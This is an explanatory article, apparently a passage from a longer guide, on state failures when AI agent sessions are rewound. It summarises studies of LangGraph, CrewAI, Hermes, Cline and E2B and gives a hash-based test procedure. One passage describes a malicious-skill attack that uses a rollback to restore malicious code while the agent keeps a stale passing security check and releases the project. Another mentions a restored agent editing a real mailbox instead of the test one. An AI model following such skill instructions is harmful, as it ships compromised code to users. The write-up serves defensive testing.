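Wu and colleagues divide the ways a restore can go wrong into five classes. The examples for the changed outside world and the diverging replay are theirs, and the others come from the running example.

| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | The configuration file goes back to 30, but a server that the checkpoint didn't cover still uses 60 | 67.2% |
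| Contradictory internal state | The conversation reports passing tests, but the file is an untested version | 28.2% |
| Changed outside world | The agent restores a list of employees who may receive confidential documents, and one has since left | 11.4% |
| Diverging replay | A random sample of tests finds a bug, the session crashes, and the sample drawn after the restore misses it | 67.7% |
| Forgotten effect | The agent emails the colleague again because it has no record of the first email | 2.3% |

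The 67.2 percent from the first section and the other rates all come from the same 1,735 runs, with DeepSeek-V4 as the model. Of the 347 tasks, 241 came from Terminal-Bench and 106 from AgentBench, which covers shell commands, databases and a simulated household. AI agents recorded each run, worked out which events depended on which, and predicted failures. They then restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own restore function and checked which of the predicted failures appeared. To find diverging replays, they reran the rest of the session three times. A run could show several failures, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

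The next table gives the share of each system's 347 runs that showed each failure, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| System | Missing state | Contradictory state | Changed world | Diverging replay | Forgotten effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86.5% | 0% | 28.5% | 65.7% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 79.5% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | 73.2% | 69.2% | 12.7% | 63.4% | 3.2% |
| Cline | 81.8% | 71.8% | 0% | 79.3% | 1.2% |
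| E2B | 0% | 0% | 15.9% | 50.4% | 0.3% |

The pattern follows from what each system saves. LangGraph and CrewAI leave out the project files, so a lot is missing after a restore. But they take each checkpoint at a single point in the workflow, so the parts they save are consistent with each other. Hermes and Cline save file snapshots separately from the conversation, and in about seven out of ten runs the two contradicted each other after the restore. E2B's machine snapshots prevent both kinds of failure inside the machine, but half of its replays still took a different course.

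### What the rates leave open

Cline lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both, and Wu and colleagues don't say which option they used. If they restored only one, the 71.8 percent measures how often that causes a contradiction, and restoring both would probably cause far fewer. The figure for Hermes has a similar problem. `/rollback` undoes only the last turn of the conversation, so restoring a randomly chosen checkpoint will often leave later turns in place.

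The researchers counted missing or contradictory state only if it was "security-relevant", but they defined this broadly to include any state whose change could make the task fail or alter its outcome. In a coding task, that could include most of the files the agent works on. They checked every run by hand and found that 98.7 percent of the failures their pipeline reported were genuine and that it had missed almost none. This shows that the pipeline applied the definition accurately, but not that each failure would have mattered to a user. Precision was lowest for missing state, at 96.6 percent. If the table contains the pipeline's uncorrected reports, about 40 of the 1,166 reports of missing state were false alarms, and removing them would lower the rate to about 65 percent.

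The rate for diverging replays depends on how often the researchers tried. Suppose they counted a run if any of its three replays diverged, and every replay had the same independent chance $q$ of doing so. Then

$$1 - (1 - q)^3 = 0.677$$

and $q$ is about 0.31. At the other extreme, some sessions might always diverge and the rest never, in which case one replay each would have found the same 67.7 percent. So a single replay would have given a rate between 31 and 68 percent. Much of this probably has nothing to do with rewinding, since an agent that does the same task twice from the beginning also tends to take different routes.

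Forgotten effects were rare mostly because few tasks sent anything to an outside service. The 2.3 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often they would occur with an agent that sends email or makes payments all day, and the pipeline also missed about a tenth of them. The zero for Cline under "changed world" is also weak evidence, because Wu and colleagues demonstrated the mail-forwarding mistake on Cline, where the restored agent changed the real mailbox instead of the test one. The benchmark tasks apparently didn't create the conditions for that mistake.

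All these rates count mismatches, not failed tasks, but attackers can exploit the mismatches. The researchers built attacks on 30 of the confirmed failures, each using a malicious skill, and all 30 worked.

A separate demonstration on Hermes shows how such an attack works. A skill tells the agent to remove malicious code from a project, run the security check and then load a release file from a location that doesn't exist. The release stops, and the skill recommends `/rollback` to the checkpoint before the cleanup. The user agrees, which restores the malicious code, but the agent still has the passing result from the security check and releases the project. Each instruction looks reasonable, and a recent tool for detecting malicious skills didn't flag this one. A user could make the same mistake without an attacker by rolling back after an unrelated error.

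### A contract for resuming

The five classes describe failures but don't give developers precise rules to follow. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) proposes six rules for any framework that saves a workflow and continues it later. Khan modeled them in TLA+, a language for describing a system exactly enough that a program can check every state the system can reach. Khan then added faults based on problems in real frameworks to see which rules each fault would break. Several of the rules concern workflows that pause until a person approves the next action.

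| Rule | A fault that breaks it | Where the fault comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the saved state | Recovery reruns the earlier steps but reuses the result of the approved one | LangGraph after a crash |
| No outside effect happens twice | Recovery starts again from the first step | CrewAI's restore |
| A new answer at an old checkpoint gets its own result | The framework repeats the result of the first answer | LangGraph |
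| Save only valid state | The framework stores data of the wrong type | LangGraph |
| Use each approval once | A stray approval after the end repeats the approved action | A bug report |
| The same saved record leads to the same recovery | Recovery sometimes skips a step and sometimes repeats it | A flaw in the order in which LangGraph saves data; Khan saw no wrong recovery result from it |

The model without faults satisfied all six rules in every state the program could reach, including a larger version with 7.4 million distinct states. When Khan added the faults to the small version, the checker found a violation within four to six steps. The faults often broke other rules besides the one they targeted. For example, starting again from the first step broke three rules. Khan also checks that a workflow eventually finishes, since a framework that refused every request to resume would otherwise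 pass.

This proof applies to the model rather than to any product, so Khan tested five frameworks separately. The tests replaced the language model with fixed Python steps, which removed the randomness that complicates replays. Each step that represented an outside action, such as a payment, increased a count kept outside the framework.

That outside count mattered most for CrewAI 1.15.2. Khan tested its flows, which are chains of steps that share saved data. The first step sets a number to 1, the second raises it to 11, and in the test the second step crashed. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restore continues without rerunning completed work. After the restore, the saved number was correctly 11, but the outside count showed that the first step had run twice. If that step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice, and CrewAI's saved state wouldn't have shown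 it. The documentation's strongest promise about skipping finished tasks applies to CrewAI's crews, which Khan didn't test.

LangGraph 1.2.9 also repeated finished work after a crash. Khan stopped a two-step workflow after each of its five save operations in turn. Resuming from any of the four points where the workflow was unfinished reran work the first step had already done.

In another test, LangGraph paused for a yes-or-no answer and received a yes. Khan then went back to the same checkpoint and answered no, but LangGraph still returned the result for yes. With live Claude models in place of the fixed steps, this happened in all 80 runs. When two programs answered the same pause at the same time, LangGraph carried out the approved action twice in all 10 attempts. When 16 programs answered at once, it carried out the action 16 times on a single approval.

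Khan makes no claim about how often users run into these faults, and the results apply only to the versions tested. The repository containing the tests was still private when the paper came out, so readers couldn't rerun them. But the method is easy to copy, and its main idea, keeping a count of effects outside the system being tested, can be used with any agent.

### A test for your own sessions

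The following test checks the agent's readings, its outside actions and what it does next. It uses hashes, short codes that are computed from a text and change when the text does.

1. **Record.** Each time the agent reads a file, log the file's name, the step and a hash of the text it received. For a test run or a search, log a hash of every file in the project, because the result may depend on any of them. Log outside actions too, and keep the whole log where no rewind will restore it.
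2. **Restore.** Go back to a checkpoint with the rewind option you want to test.
3. **List the readings that no longer match.** For each file, find the latest log entry whose text is still in the restored context. Read the file again and compare the hashes. Do the same for test runs and searches.
4. **Check the effects.** Compare the logged actions with the service's own records, such as the sent-mail folder, and then with the restored context.
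5. **Replay and compare.** Let the agent carry on with a new task several times, and compare the results with those from sessions that were never rewound.

In the running example, steps 3 and 4 would give these results:

| Log entry | Files rewound | Conversation rewound | Both rewound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder listing at prompt 2, with `retry.sh` | Replaced by the later rename | No match | No match |
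| `config.toml` at prompt 2, timeout 30 | Replaced by the later edit | No match | Match |
| `config.toml` at prompt 3, timeout 60 | No match | Not in the context | Not in the context |
| Test run at prompt 4 | No match | Not in the context | Not in the context |
| Email to the colleague | Sent, in the context | Sent, missing from the context | Sent, missing from the context |

Using the latest entry prevents a misleading result. After the files-only rewind, the file contains 30 again, which matches the reading from prompt 2. But the context also contains the later edit to 60, and the agent will probably go by that value.

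A failed match is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove harm. If a formatter has changed only the spacing in a file, the hash changes but the agent's information about the file is still correct. The output of a command that prints the time will never match, so it is better to hash the files the command depends on. Hashes also miss anything that isn't in a file. For example, finding out which timeout a running server uses requires querying the server.

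Chai and colleagues offer some further checks for checkpoints that cover a whole machine. After restoring a container, they test whether its services respond and whether they can take a screenshot. In separate tests, they compare what the agent sees and the task's score before and after the restore. They warn that passing these checks doesn't prove the two states are equivalent, or that the session will continue in the same way if it depends on outside services or on events with unpredictable timing.

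#### Running the replays

Replays should never touch real services. In the running example, the team would connect the agent to a test mailbox that already contains the email from prompt 4, restore the session and ask for a timeout of 45 and a notice to the team. A good run ends with 45 in the configuration file, one script called `backoff.sh` with no new `retry.sh` beside it, and exactly one new email, which corrects the earlier figure of 60. These outcomes are a better basis for comparison than the agent's wording or the order of its steps, which can vary harmlessly.

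The team needs sessions without a rewind for comparison because agents make mistakes in ordinary sessions too. It can set one up by starting a new conversation on the same final files, with an accurate description of the project and the email. If the agent forgets the notice in 3 of 20 sessions of each kind, the rewind probably isn't the cause. The rewind probably is the cause if the agent sends a misleading email in 12 of 20 rewound sessions and none of the 20 ordinary ones.

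A handful of replays will miss rarer errors. If an error happens with probability $p$ in each replay, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ replays is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If an error happens in one session out of ten, three replays will reveal it only 27 percent of the time, and 22 replays are needed to reach 90 percent. In one of Khan's tests with live models, even 40 runs without a violation were compatible with a true rate of up to 9 percent. It therefore makes sense to test the rewind function with fixed steps first, as Khan did, because one run is enough to show whether a file comes back or an action repeats. The slower replays with a model can then be used mainly to test how the agent behaves.

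The same set-up can test a rewind note by running half of the replays with the note and half without. If the agent still takes very different routes with the note, the note may not be specific enough. Wu and colleagues found that replays diverged more when the restored state didn't specify what to do next, what counted as success or how the environment was set up. For the timeout, the note could add that the agent should edit the file before it writes to anyone, that the tests must pass with the new value, and that the tests need the local database running.
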